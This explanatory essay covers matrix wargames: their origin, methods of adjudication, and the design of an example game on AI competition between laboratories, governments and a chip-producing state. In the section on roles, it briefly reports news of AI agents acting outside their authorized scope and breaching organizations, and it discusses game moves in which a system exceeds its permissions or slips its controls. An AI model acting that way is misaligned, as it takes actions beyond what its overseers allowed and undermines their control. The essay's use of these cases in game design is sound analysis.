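# Matrix games and argument-based adjudication for modeling AI competition

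## What a matrix game is

A matrix game is a game in which players represent the sides in a rivalry and argue about whether proposed actions would succeed. Players can propose any action they can give reasons for, and the others give reasons why it should fail. Someone then estimates the chance of success, and a dice roll decides the outcome. Suppose six people are playing out the competition between AI laboratories and governments, and it is the turn of a player whose laboratory has fallen behind. She proposes that her firm hires away the engineers who run a rival's largest computing cluster, delaying the rival's next model by six months. She argues that her firm has just raised money, the engineers are angry about a cancelled project, and the two offices are in the same city. The rival's player objects that the engineers would lose valuable shares by leaving, and the government's player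 adds that half of them hold visas tied to their current employer. The umpire, who runs the game, sets the chance of success at 40 percent and rolls the dice. If the action succeeds, the engineers leave, and every later proposal has to start from that fact. If it fails, they stay for the reasons the other players gave.

A matrix game has an open action set, meaning that nobody lists the possible moves in advance. A player can try to poach engineers, for example, even if no rule mentions it. In a rule-bound game, the rules list the permitted moves and determine their results.

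Players call a proposal of this kind an argument, which usually consists of an action, a result and up to three reasons. The handbook of Wargame Developments (2019), a British society of hobby wargamers, gives an example from the Peninsular War. Wellington fortifies a town, with the result that its defenses improve, because he has trained labor, an experienced engineer and money from London. A successful argument stays in force until another one overturns it. Players may argue about their own troops, the enemy's troops, the weather, public opinion, the politicians at home and even the rules of the game.

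### Origin and spread

Chris Engle, an American psychiatric social worker and wargamer, invented the matrix game in 1988. He states that date on the page where he gives his games away, and adds that his second article on the subject coined the name. Bob Cordery, who ran some of the first matrix games in Britain, writes on his blog, Wargaming Miscellany, that Engle's articles on "verbal analysis" gaming appeared in the May and July 1988 issues of *The Nugget*, the journal of Wargame Developments. Engle vouched for this account in the comments. University XP's *What are matrix games* (2025) dates the invention to 1992, and the Wargame Developments handbook dates the game's publication to that year. Engle first published the game in full in 1992, with a set of booklets, *Campaign in a Day*, and the rules he now calls the classical version.

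Engle wanted one player to be able to role-play an entire country. Designers at the time did this by giving a numerical value to everything they thought relevant and using formulas to determine how the values affected one another. According to a newsgroup text that Lo (1999) passed on, people told Engle that only a number-based system would work. He thought numbers failed to capture a nation's culture, beliefs and self-image. According to the same text, his solution drew on Kant for a framework of words and on Hegel for the idea that argument and counter-argument lead to a synthesis. Hegel's influence is easy to see in the July 1988 article, where two players give opposing accounts of how an event turns out and argue over which is better. A referee decides if they cannot agree quickly.

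The early games gave players some help in thinking of moves. Each player drew on a set of cue words such as "ambush", "supply lines", "shame" and "weather effect", and built an argument around a few of them. In 1991 Cordery and Tim Price ran a Peninsular War game twice at the society's conference, with seven players and a pack of 54 cue cards. They concluded that an argument needed only an action, a result and three reasons, and that players could do without the cards after a couple of turns. Cordery soon replaced the pack with a printed list.

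Cordery's memory of *Save Gordon!*, Engle's game about the British expedition to the Sudan in the 1880s, shows how far players could stray from the obvious. A player on the Mahdist side, which was fighting the British, argued that the failure of a Home Rule Bill had brought down the government in London and that the new one had ordered a withdrawal. The umpire took the argument seriously because it was historically possible. The British players defeated it, but this used up their own arguments for the turn, so they could not advance. A designer listing the Mahdists' options beforehand would probably have thought of raids and sieges before parliamentary votes. This is one anecdote from a man who ran the games, so it illustrates what the format permits but not how often players make such moves.

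Professionals were slow to adopt matrix games. Cordery remembers well-known designers scorning the idea, and ShadowBox Training's *Matrix Games*, a training company's account, dates serious wargamers' interest to the last few years. Soldiers who were also hobbyists brought the format into professional use. Mouat (2020), in *Practical Advice on Matrix Games*, draws on experience of running them since 1988 and mentions one used for teaching on a cyber course at the Defence Academy of the United Kingdom. By 2016 the US Army War College was using them too, as Cordery noted in Wargaming Miscellany's *Matrix Games at US Army War College* (2016). A year later the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) included the matrix game among its recognized types. The timing owes something to a wider revival of wargaming. Curry (2020), in *Professional wargaming*, counts official handbooks from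 the US Navy, the US Army War College and the German Army as well as the British one. Adoption on this scale is good evidence that instructors find the format useful, but much weaker evidence that the events of a game resemble what would happen in the world.

### Meanings of "matrix"

Engle's matrix was originally the set of cue words. As the cards fell out of use, he began applying the word to the scenario, meaning the maps, characters, ideas and central problem that show players what kind of world they are in and leave them to imagine the rest. In *Proposed Argument Format for Engle Matrix Games*, on the Balagan blog, the matrix is the shared picture of the game world, built from the umpire's briefings, the players' existing knowledge and every argument that has succeeded so far. The blog's author says this is his own reading and differs from the original. This sense is the most useful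 for following a game because it explains what a reason is for. A player who says that her laboratory "has just raised money" is pointing to something already in the shared picture, and if nobody else can find it there, the reason is weak.

The term "matrix game" has a different meaning in game theory, and a search for it will turn up both. *MATH 340*, a set of university course notes by Friedman, introduces the mathematical kind with rock, paper, scissors. Alice chooses a row of the matrix and Betty chooses a column. The number where the row and column meet is the amount Alice wins from Betty.

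| Alice's choice | Betty: rock | Betty: paper | Betty: scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

If Alice announces a definite choice, Betty picks the column that beats it and Alice gets −1. If Alice instead announces that she will pick each row with probability one third, her average payoff against rock is (0 + 1 − 1)/3 = 0, and it is also 0 against the other columns. Betty can hold her to 0 by the same method, so 0 is the value of the game. The calculation is exact and anybody can repeat it, but the table must be complete before play starts, because players can only take actions that are in it. Engle's format has no such table, and the umpire deals with each action when a player thinks of it.

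Some writing on AI competition, including work on Intelligence Rising, a role-play exercise about the development of advanced AI, also uses the term for tables that list the players' options and what each one costs. As with the game theorist's table, someone has to draw up the options first.

### Wargames, umpires and adjudication

The UK Ministry of Defence defines a wargame as a model of warfare with a scenario in which events and the players' decisions shape each other. Decisions are central to this definition, but NATO's official definition leaves them out. According to the ministry's handbook, matrix games often cover politics, economics and society without any fighting, so people tend to call them games rather than wargames.

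Whether matrix games are wargames is disputed. Mouat's guide tells newcomers that they differ from normal wargames, and the published scenario *Bear Rising* uses the same sentence. Rocky Mountain Navy's *Entering the matrix doesn’t mean exiting from #wargames* (2019), a blog post by a wargaming professional, objects to this distinction and insists that matrix games are wargames. Under the ministry's definition, they are. They differ from most other wargames in how few rules they have and in how players find out what happened.

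Adjudication is the procedure that decides what follows from a move. The umpire runs the game and, in some versions, sets the odds that each argument succeeds. Other authors use "referee", "facilitator" or "adjudicator" for much the same job. Mouat also distinguishes actors from players. An actor is a role, such as a state, a hacking collective or even an earthquake, and its players are the one or more people who speak for it.

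Turnitsa (2016), in *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, orders methods of adjudication by how much they leave to human judgment, using names from an earlier author, Wiggins. In rigid adjudication, the game system determines the outcome, whether it consists of printed tables or a computer program. Most board wargames work this way. The method needs no referees, and it is fast if the system takes in data and returns results quickly. However, the system can't resolve player actions that its designer did not foresee.

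In free adjudication, referees watch what the players do and use their own expertise to decide the consequences. They can handle unforeseen cases and tell players what a success or failure means, whereas a table would give only losses. Turnitsa objects that free adjudication takes a great deal of the referees' time and lets in their opinions and biases. The ministry's handbook also warns that adjudicators can become the dominant player.

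When the Prussian general staff took up the *Kriegsspiel* (German for "wargame") in 1824, an umpire applied elaborate rules to the orders of two sides who could not see each other. The rules proved slow and laborious, and after 1870 umpires increasingly ruled from their own sense of what was militarily probable. The Wargame Developments handbook strongly defends the umpires, arguing that a rule writer has whims too and must set probabilities without seeing the situations to which players will apply them. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks rulebooks are objective, but it does not answer another complaint the handbook reports, that each game judged this way is unique and no other group can reproduce it. A bad guess in a rulebook affects every game in the same way, so a second team can find it and change it.

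Semi-rigid adjudication is a compromise in which rules or tables produce a result that an umpire may adapt or overrule. According to Turnitsa, this bases results on data while still letting referees deal with events outside the system's scope. It is slower, because referees need as much time as they would without the system and must also enter its inputs and read its outputs.

In open adjudication, the participants describe and defend their actions, then discuss as a group which would prevail. This draws on everyone's knowledge but takes up the whole group's time. Turnitsa classes the matrix game as a variation that makes the open method systematic. In a matrix game, players argue for an action, opponents argue against it, the referee assigns a probability, and a die roll determines the result.

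The classification is a little too neat. A referee who assigns the probability uses the judgment that defines free adjudication, including its bias, and in versions where players vote on the odds, the group makes that judgment instead. Turnitsa also holds that chance has no place where no formal system decides, yet nearly every matrix game uses dice. It is safer to say that the discussion is open and that who has the final say varies. Readers therefore can't tell much about how a matrix game produced its results unless they know who set the odds.

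A game can restrict what players do and still judge the results freely. Free *Kriegsspiel*, for example, could keep its tables for movement and deployment while leaving battles to the umpire. A matrix game loosens both the limits on moves and the rules for judging results. The ministry's handbook recommends rigid, computerized methods for clear, well-defined problems and freer ones for "soft" problems that depend on human behavior. It also credits matrix games in particular with stimulating creativity and novel outcomes. These are the judgments of experienced practitioners, and the handbook does not base them on a trial comparing formats.

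### Formal race models and AI competition

From here on, AI competition means the rivalry of laboratories and states over the capability of their systems, the advanced chips that train and run them, the talent of a small pool of researchers, the security of models and secrets against theft, and the safety of what they build. A competitor in a hurry may be tempted to skimp on safety. A formal race model is a mathematical model of this competition with stated actors, choices, payoffs and information. A modeler might name two laboratories, let each divide its effort between speed and safety, assign values to winning, losing and an accident, and specify what each knows of the other's progress. The modeler then derives what the laboratories would do from these assumptions, and can change one number and derive it again. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, models in general cost a lot to set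 up but are repeatable and quick to vary, while wargames are cheap to set up and flexible but hard to repeat. The players who objected to the poaching of the engineers could bring shares and visas into the race without anyone's permission, whereas a modeler would have had to think of them beforehand.

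## Deciding on an open format and setting up the game

Whether a group should allow open moves depends on what it wants from its game. Ellie Bartels co-directs the gaming center at RAND, an American policy research institute. She told The Risk Calculus, a University of California, Berkeley podcast, that she first decides whether a game should teach or find something out. Strict rules can teach players about a problem the designer already understands well, but a designer who wants to learn from the players has to leave them room to explain how they think the problem works.

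Bartels sorts research games into four kinds using two questions. The first is whether the game is about a problem or about possible solutions. The second is whether the results only have to inform the people involved or must also persuade outsiders.

| Kind of game | Purpose | A question about AI competition | Suitable format |
|---|---|---|---|
| System exploration | To bring out how experts think a problem works | Who could slow a laboratory down, and how? | Open moves, outcomes judged in discussion |
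| Innovation | To find options that break with present policy | What could two governments do after an AI accident that neither has planned? | Open moves, outcomes judged in discussion |
| Alternative conditions | To compare decisions under different circumstances | Do laboratories release models sooner when they cannot see each other's progress? | Fixed moves and rules, identical except for the condition under study |
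| Evaluation | To try out a proposed policy | What goes wrong if outside evaluators can halt a release? | Outcomes based on data, with room for opponents to improvise |

Bartels specifies the format for only two of these. She wants loose rules for system exploration, because the designer doesn't yet know enough to write strict ones, and she wants the outcomes of an evaluation game to agree with technical data or historical experience. The other entries in the last column are inferences. An innovation game with a fixed list of moves could only produce options its designer had already thought of. Open moves are a problem in an alternative conditions game, which Bartels compares to an A/B test, because a difference between the two versions might come from one inventive player rather than the changed condition.

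Evaluation games need a mixture of open and structured elements. Bartels values them for exposing bad consequences that a policy's supporters failed to anticipate, so the players trying to get around the policy need freedom even if data determine the results. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), a paper on Intelligence Rising, summarizes Bartels's 2020 review differently, saying that an evaluation game judges the participants' actions against a standard. That is closer to testing the players than testing a policy, and a group planning an evaluation game should decide which it wants to do.

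Shubik and Brewer (1971), in *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming*, called free-form games unscientific because nobody could replicate them, but found that rigid games often lacked substance, and proposed combining the two. Even when an open game works, its results are modest. According to War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, broad questions tend to produce topics for further analysis, while focused ones more often produce specific hypotheses. Some questions don't need a game. Bartels would use real observations where good ones exist and test a machine directly if the question is about its performance. By the same reasoning, a group that wants to know how many chips a training run needs should calculate it.

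### Schelling's argument

Thomas Schelling, an economist and nuclear strategist, argued for games in "The Role of War Games and Exercises", his chapter in the 1987 book *Managing Nuclear Operations*, and his argument also bears on the choice of format. Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling a Person Cannot Draw Up a List of Things* (2020) reprints a long extract, and Lytwyn, in *Understanding Future Conflict Escalation Dynamics with Analytic Gaming*, places the start of the passage on page 429. Schelling had been defending such games for decades. A Horse of Peas' *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007) describes a 1964 exchange of drafts in which he, Robert Levine and William Jones discussed the strengths and weaknesses of crisis gaming.

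The chapter first lists the everyday merits of games. They motivate people, who learn the streets of Berlin faster in a game than from a map, and they let officials mock their own government's policies while playing a role. Schelling concedes that none of these merits shows that ordinary analysis could not, in principle, reach the same results. He then offers what he calls an impossibility theorem, which is that a person, however rigorous or imaginative, cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him".

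The theorem is true almost by definition. Anyone who writes down a move has thought of it, so nobody can list the moves that would never occur to them. Someone else could list those moves, however, so the theorem shows the need for a second person, not for a game. Schelling went further and claimed that games could produce insights that analysis, reflection and discussion could not, but a colleague who reads and discusses a draft can also supply a missing move. There is still a good case for games, though it is weaker than a theorem, because a game has two advantages over the colleague. An opponent gains by finding whatever the other side has missed, and each move creates a situation that nobody was thinking about when play began.

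Schelling was defending games in general, but his argument can be extended to favor an open format, because the designer of a rule-bound game also draws up a list of moves. Players can combine the listed moves in surprising ways, as chess players do, but they cannot add new ones. In an open game, the possible moves are whatever the players think of.

An open format removes the designer's blind spots but leaves the players'. If six colleagues share the same training and read the same newsletters, their moves may be hardly more varied than one person's. They may even do worse than a rulebook, since a designer who has spent months on the subject can list moves that six people won't think of in an afternoon. Conversable Economist makes a related point in favor of structure, which is that writing down the parts of an economic model forces people to consider connections they would otherwise have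 missed, although the wrong model can mislead them.

A designer can get some of this benefit without limiting players to a fixed list of moves. Mouat still uses cue cards, which point to a capability or a weakness that players can exploit. The cards prompt players without restricting them, but they also draw attention to whatever the designer thought of. He reports that the counters on the map have the same effect, and that most arguments are about military action if all the counters represent military units. His report comes from running matrix games, while the rest of the case for open moves is reasoning. To test that reasoning, a group would need a list of expected moves written before play.

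### Roles

The example from here on is a system exploration game that starts in early 2027. Players examine what could change the ranking of the laboratories over the next year and a half. The six roles are the US government, the Chinese government, a leading US laboratory, a trailing US laboratory, a Chinese laboratory and a state that produces advanced chips. The laboratories are fictional so that players argue about the laboratories' positions and not about real executives.

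Mouat recommends six to eight roles, preferably an even number, because he thinks a game's insights come from action and counter-action. He usually starts with the two main rivals and a main supporter for each, then adds their domestic opponents, or partners with aims of their own. The last role may be an outside power. The six roles roughly follow this pattern, with the chip-producing state as the outside power.

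Since each role makes one argument per turn, the number of roles on a side determines how much that side can do. Sponsors often want a role for every state involved. Mouat warns that in a game about the Baltic, this could leave Russia with one action against seven. He would merge the small states into blocs rather than give the outnumbered side extra actions, which slow the game down. The AI game could have the same imbalance, since three of its roles are American, and if the chip-producing state relies on American protection, two Chinese roles could face four opponents. The designer therefore has to make sure that the roles on the American side have conflicting interests. The trailing laboratory gains when the leading one has a setback, and the chip-producing state would like to sell to everybody.

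Deciding whether the AI systems need their own role is harder. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic acted outside their authorized scope, according to reports in Fortune (*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, August 2026) and Anadolu Agency (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). A laboratory's player has little reason to propose that the laboratory's own system slips its controls, and a rival will propose it only when it is useful. Without a separate role for the AI systems, players may therefore raise the possibility only to hurt a competitor, or not at all.

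The format allows a player to speak for "the AI", just as it allows one to play an earthquake. But this role turns many systems in several companies into one character with a single will. Whoever writes that character's goals decides in advance a question the game might have explored. The character would also get an argument every turn, so AI systems would cause trouble as regularly as governments make policy.

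Mouat describes two devices that could help, although he designed neither for this purpose. An expert on the subject can make an argument about unintended consequences at the end of each turn, or a role can stay silent until events become important enough for it to act. Mouat found that the silent role worked far better than he had expected. The example game uses the end-of-turn argument, so the expert can propose that a hurried release has led to a system exceeding its permissions, and the players can dispute it. A game mainly about losing control of AI would have more reason to include the silent role.

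### Briefings and goals

Mouat advises assigning roles before anyone reads the scenario, citing research on role-play rather than on matrix games. Each player should then get a briefing of at most one side of paper that covers politics, military matters, the economy, society and infrastructure from that role's point of view. He often pastes in text from a government website or state media. This gives players the right voice and keeps the material unclassified, so other groups can play the same game and compare results.

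The United States and China use different names for their AI talks, and each government's briefing in the game should use its own. In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China (Axios, September 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, September 2026, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*). A neutral name would hide that the two sides may want different things from the talks.

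Some historical evidence suggests that the way designers present a situation can change what people decide. In the 1950s, two RAND divisions built games about nuclear war. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) reports that the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons while the social scientists showed restraint. The article attributes the difference mainly to the greater realism of the social scientists' game, which engaged the players' emotions. However, these were role-play exercises, not matrix games, and the two groups might have behaved differently in any game, which makes the effect of realism hard to isolate.

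The designer can hand out goals in a recreational game, but Mouat prefers players in an analytical game to work out their own from the briefing, which also shows whether they have read it. At least one goal should cover four or five years, so that players cannot blame the game if they only react to crises. He suggests adding an exclamation mark to each goal, as in "Stay in power!", and rewriting any that look silly with one, such as a sentence about ensuring the continuity of the electoral process.

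If players choose their own goals, the designer cannot dictate conflict but can make it likely by writing briefings in which several roles need the same thing. The table lists goals that players in the example might reasonably choose.

| Role | Likely goals | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| US government | Stay ahead of China! No disaster on our watch! | The leading laboratory can move faster than officials can check its work |
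| Chinese government | Never depend on foreign chips! | The US government, and the years it takes to build factories |
| Leading US laboratory | Stay first! | A hungry rival, and a government that may slow it down |
| Trailing US laboratory | Catch up before the money runs out! | The leader has already ordered more chips |
| Chinese laboratory | Win customers abroad! | Its own government wants to keep the best systems at home |
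| Chip-producing state | Sell to both sides and stay safe! | Each government wants it to refuse the other |

The US government has two conflicting goals. Mouat represents such divisions by giving one role to a team whose members have conflicting briefs. If they cannot agree on an argument, the team takes no action that turn. In the example, one player speaks for national security officials and another for officials who want American companies to grow. Giving each faction its own role would add yet another American argument to every turn.

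### Starting facts

Mouat counts anything in the briefings, or added by a successful argument, as an established fact. Players can use established facts as reasons immediately, but they must first win an argument for any assumption, even a reasonable one. Each fact in a briefing therefore gives some player a reason they don't have to argue for, so the designer should check who benefits.

The example takes three facts from the news of September 2026:

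- Trump and six companies, among them Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (September 2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. NDTV Profit (September 2026), in *'Robust Internal Control'*, describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. In the game, both US laboratories have signed.
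- The United States and China have agreed on a channel for AI incidents as well as the dialogue, and Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November.
- Anthropic has committed itself to accepting embedded evaluators, meaning outside examiners who work inside the company. OpenAI has pledged to match this, as ANI (September 2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*. In the game, both US laboratories have made the pledge.

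All three work well in the game because they are promises, and players can argue about whether anyone keeps them. The trailing laboratory's player might propose dropping its external auditor to save two months, arguing that no court can stop it. The US government's player could object that officials would remember this when awarding contracts.

On October 4, Trump named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (October 2026). Because the news keeps changing, a group preparing the game should update the facts just before play, and if it plays before 2027, it has to agree on what happens in the meantime. In Mouat's procedure for small groups, each participant writes down the three most important things that will happen in the interval, from their role's point of view. Everyone then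 votes on whether each event will happen, with "not sure" as an option, and the facilitator ranks the events by their votes. Six roles produce up to 18 events, though some will overlap. One might be that the November exchange took place, and another that evaluators have started work at the leading laboratory.

The procedure is quick and gives players a stake in the starting situation. But it favors events most of them already expect, which is a drawback in a game meant to uncover the unexpected. The umpire could offset this by drawing one of the low-ranked events at random and making it a fact too.

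The designer still has to give people a reason to act. In the example, the reason is a fictional announcement by the chip-producing state that its 2027 output will fall a fifth short of orders. All the other roles want those chips or care who gets them. The Chinese laboratory also starts with too few chips for its largest planned training run, and any argument that depends on this run carries a penalty until the laboratory finds a new supply. Mouat uses the same kind of penalty in a game about Iraq, where the government's incompetence counts against its arguments until someone reforms the government.

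### Turns and secret moves

A turn should be long enough for a typical action to take effect and short enough for other players to respond before it is too late. Mouat suggests two to four weeks for a game about hacking. Training a model or drafting an export rule takes longer, so a turn in the example represents three months. If the trailing laboratory succeeds in poaching its rival's engineers, the rival's next model is delayed by two turns, which gives the rival time to respond. Players can still start longer projects, such as a chip factory that may not open before the game ends. If the argument for the factory succeeds, work on it continues unless someone stops it.

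Mouat recommends at least six turns, enough for two cycles of action, reaction and counter-action, each turn lasting no more than half an hour. With six roles and six turns, that allows about five minutes per argument and produces 36 arguments in three hours, not counting those about unintended consequences. The example runs from early 2027 to mid-2028. If a group has a whole day, he would rather run the game twice than double its length, because long games drift from the situation they were designed to explore. Jones (1985) found in *On Free-Form Gaming* that free-form games could rarely follow a crisis from beginning to end, which is another reason to start close to the decisions of interest.

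Players normally argue openly. For a secret move, a player writes the argument and hands it to the umpire, who settles it when it becomes relevant. Mouat limits this to specific deceptions that an opponent might encounter later, such as the false documents that Emmanuel Macron's campaign left for hackers in 2017. In the AI game, the leading laboratory could plant a flawed copy of its model on a server it expects a thief to search. The note has to name the server and the flaw, or the two players will argue about what it covers.

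There are good reasons to keep secret moves rare, since they slow the game and other players cannot dispute them. But secrecy matters greatly in AI competition, where a laboratory may not know how far ahead its rival is. Arguing openly about a breakthrough reveals it to every player, including those whose roles would not know about it. Giving players private facts at the start solves part of this problem. For example, the player running the leading laboratory could learn from the briefing that the laboratory's newest model has failed a safety test, and then decide whether to reveal it.

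### Players

Mouat would keep a game below 20 players and cast people who suit their roles, since a shy person would be unconvincing as a dictator. He also wants players with different opinions and knowledge, and he warns that a group can vary in ethnicity and gender but still think alike. Jones says the players must together know the issues and processes in the game. The example game needs someone who knows how laboratories train models, someone who knows export controls and someone who knows Chinese politics, without whom the players will learn only what they themselves imagine Beijing would do.

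In War Room's *Like Your Brain Has Just Gone To*, a game designer argues for including people from outside the usual policy and defense circles but admits that finding them takes work. Organizers are tempted to invite colleagues instead, because they are available and already know the subject.

A team of several people has more knowledge, but it can also hide what each member thinks. Bartels told The Risk Calculus that in games about escalation, groups have often chosen something different from the average choice their members would have made alone. The two players who share the US government should therefore each write down their preferred move before they confer.

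### How set-up goes wrong

CNA's *Wargame Pathologies* (2019), which grew out of the research organization's discussions with the US Naval War College, divides a wargame into ten elements, including the objectives, scenario, participants and audience, and examines how each can fail. Three set-up mistakes deserve particular attention in a matrix game because it has few rules to correct a poor start.

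A briefing can hint at the answer its author expects. Suppose both governments' briefings mention that nobody has yet tested the incident channel. By the second turn, both governments will probably have used it, and the sponsor may conclude that the channel is vital. The umpire can spot this problem during play when players in different roles make the same proposal in the briefing's own words and, when asked why, cite the briefing instead of events in the game. To catch it earlier, the designer can show the briefings to somebody who isn't playing and ask them what the designer hopes will happen. If they guess correctly, the briefings need rewriting.

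If the players share one outlook, arguments go through without serious objections and everyone's estimates of the odds are close. Agreement can be harmless late in the game, when Mouat expects more arguments to succeed automatically as people adjust to the story they have built. It is more suspicious in the first two turns, especially over a claim that specialists dispute, such as whether China can make its own advanced chips within a year. The umpire can ask a player to make the best case against the claim. If nobody can, adding another member would help the group more than playing another turn.

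When the roles have no conflicting goals, the players strike deals between turns and nobody loses anything. When one player is outnumbered by opponents, that player spends every turn undoing what the others have done. Cooperation can still be a real finding, because rivals sometimes have good reasons to make a deal. To tell whether it is a finding or a product of the game's design, the umpire can ask what each role gave up. If the leading laboratory agreed to delay a release and its player can say what it lost by waiting, the agreement is worth studying. If no one gave up anything, the designer probably gave the roles goals that didn't conflict.

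## Settling a move by argument and dice

In the second turn of the example game, the Chinese laboratory has too few chips for its largest planned training run, and it needs export licenses from the US government to get more. The player running the laboratory offers foreign inspectors lasting access to its largest training cluster in exchange for the licenses. The group now has to work out whether this bargain would succeed.

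### From proposal to result

The player should talk to the two governments before she argues for anything. Mouat lists arguing that another player's role agrees to something as a common error, since that player is in the room and can answer. He leaves time between turns for players to negotiate. Suppose the Chinese government's player allows the offer, and the two players who share the US government would accept it if Congress went along. The remaining uncertainty, and therefore the argument, is about people nobody plays, mainly the members of Congress who could block the licenses.

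She then states the action and its intended effect: the laboratory admits a permanent team of inspectors and, as a result, receives enough chips to start its planned run within two turns. Mouat wants a measurable effect, and the quantity and deadline provide one. Balagan instead treats the benefit as something the player hopes for, so a successful roll would bring in the inspectors but not necessarily the chips. The umpire has to choose between these readings before anyone rolls.

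New players often leave out the effect. When two people played a scenario by Balagan's author, they often stated only an action, and some of their reasons had no basis in the briefing or earlier play. To address this, Mouat has players in two opposed roles each rehearse a sample argument before the first turn.

The player gives three reasons why the bargain should succeed:

- The laboratory needs the chips so badly that Congress can expect it to keep its word.
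- The two governments already have an AI dialogue in which they can settle the terms.
- Both US laboratories have promised to accept embedded evaluators, so there is a model for letting outsiders work inside a laboratory.

All three rest on established facts from the briefings. The other players give two reasons against:

- China could expel the inspectors once the chips had arrived, and nobody could take the chips back.
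- Inspectors at one cluster would not see a training run at another, so Congress would doubt the value of the inspections.

The Chinese government's player also remarks that the inspectors will learn how the laboratory trains its models. In Mouat's view, a player who objects only to an action's consequences has accepted that it works, and the discussion should move on to the quality of the result. Because the remark describes a consequence of the bargain and gives no reason why it would fail, the umpire ignores it when setting the odds and returns to it at the end of the turn.

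Mouat compares the procedure to a court, where one side speaks, the others respond and nobody interrupts. If no one can think of an objection, the argument succeeds without a roll, so a poorly informed group will let arguments succeed too easily. Here there are objections, so someone has to set the odds.

### Two dice and a count of reasons

Engle's *free engle matrix games* gives the simplest rule. A player says what happens next, and anyone who dislikes it can demand a roll of two six-sided dice. It happens on a 7 or more, so every challenged statement has a 58 percent chance (21 of 36 possible rolls), whether it concerns a press release or a treaty.

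In a common variant, which Mouat calls weighted probabilities, each strong reason in favor adds 1 to the roll and each strong reason against subtracts 1. Adding 1 to the roll has the same effect as lowering the score needed by 1.

| Score needed | Ways to roll it, out of 36 | Chance of success | Successes per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5 | 30 | 83% | 5.0 |
| At least 6 | 26 | 72% | 2.6 |
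| At least 7 | 21 | 58% | 1.4 |
| At least 8 | 15 | 42% | 0.71 |
| At least 9 | 10 | 28% | 0.38 |
| At least 10 | 6 | 17% | 0.20 |
| At least 11 | 3 | 8% | 0.09 |

The inspection bargain has three reasons for it and two against, a balance of +1. The player therefore needs to roll 6 or higher on two dice, which gives her a 72 percent chance.

An extra reason adds more percentage points in the middle of the table than at the bottom. One more good reason raises the chance of success from 58.3 to 72.2 percent (14 points) for a player who needs a 7, but from 8.3 to 16.7 percent (8 points) for a player who needs an 11. The dice rule still seems sound, because each extra reason roughly doubles the number of successes per failure (last column), wherever the player starts. Statisticians combine independent pieces of evidence in much the same way, by multiplying the odds by a factor for each piece.

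The weak point is the assumption that every reason deserves the same factor. The danger that China expels the inspectors after delivery probably matters more to Congress than the existence of a dialogue. Mouat lets the umpire correct for this by giving a compelling reason two points, or several feeble ones a single point between them. The umpire is then estimating the odds in steps of one point. Counting the expulsion objection double balances the reasons and lowers the chance to 58 percent, and counting both objections double lowers it to 42 percent.

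The rule also favors action, since an argument with balanced reasons succeeds more often than it fails. Mouat calls this a narrative bias and accepts it in recreational games because it moves the story along. For a true even chance, he uses one red die and one green, and a total of 7 fails if the red die is higher. Two dice that add up to 7 can never be equal, so the red die is higher in three of the six ways to roll a 7, which leaves 18 successes out of 36. An even chance is still an assumption. Someone who thinks that governments hardly ever admit permanent foreign inspectors would start much lower, but under the counting rule that belief can only be one more objection.

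### Estimates by the umpire or the players

The umpire can instead judge the argument as a whole. An early table that Lo relayed uses a single die. A very strong argument succeeds on a 2 or more, an average one on a 4 or more, a weak one on a 5 or more and a very weak one only on a 6. A stupid argument gets no roll. For years, Mouat formed his own opinion of the reasons, adjusted it to the general feeling in the room and rolled.

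An umpire's estimate is fast, and it helps when the players know little about the subject. The umpire can keep events consistent with research or steer them toward a teaching point. Mouat warns that the game may then feel scripted, and that it loses much of its value if players credit the outcome to the umpire instead of their own decisions. For technical questions, he would ask an expert who can explain the judgment and say why the action might fail. An expert could say whether inspectors at one site would notice signs of training at another, but Mouat would not ask an expert how Congress would react. He cites studies by Green and Armstrong and thinks role-play predicts the outcome of conflicts between people better than experts do. Those studies concern the decisions role-players reach, so they offer little evidence that the odds the same players write on a card are accurate.

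For serious policy games, Mouat now recommends giving everyone present a set of cards marked with probability estimates. After hearing the reasons, each person chooses a card without discussion, and they all reveal their choices at once. The umpire combines the estimates, and someone rolls percentage dice, which produce a number from 1 to 100.

Suppose the players of the five other roles estimate the bargain's chance of success at 15, 25, 30, 45 and 70 percent. The median, or middle estimate, is 30 percent, and the mean is 37 percent. Mouat prefers the median or the most common estimate because both are quicker to find than the mean. Here no two estimates agree, so there is no most common one.

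The median is also less sensitive to exaggerated estimates. Suppose the estimate of 70 percent came from the chip-producing state, which wants to sell the chips. If its player had said 95 percent to promote the deal, the mean would have risen to 42 percent, but the median would have stayed at 30. Mouat worries about players who vote for themselves, and suggests watching their direct competitors and barring players from judging their own arguments. He also suggests discussing extreme estimates briefly. The umpire could ask the chip-producing state's player what the others have missed, since the high estimate may be based on a fact and not just on a wish to sell.

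Estimates of a move's chance of success should be numbers. In *Dice, Risk & Adjudication*, Mouat (2025) asks what percentage people mean by "definitely" or "impossible", and points out that no adjective means a 30 percent chance of success to most people. He adds that people react differently to a 70 percent chance of success than to a 30 percent chance of failure, so the umpire should always announce the chance of success.

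Some groups skip the dice and discuss the argument until they agree whether it succeeds, though Mouat finds that this takes a long time even among professionals and may never end. Agreeing on a probability and then rolling is often quicker. Groups can also vote "agree", "disagree" or "not sure". Mouat takes a narrow majority with many unsure voters to suggest that the action has little effect and few people care. If hardly anyone is unsure, a narrow majority suggests that the action is divisive, and an opponent could exploit the backlash in a later turn.

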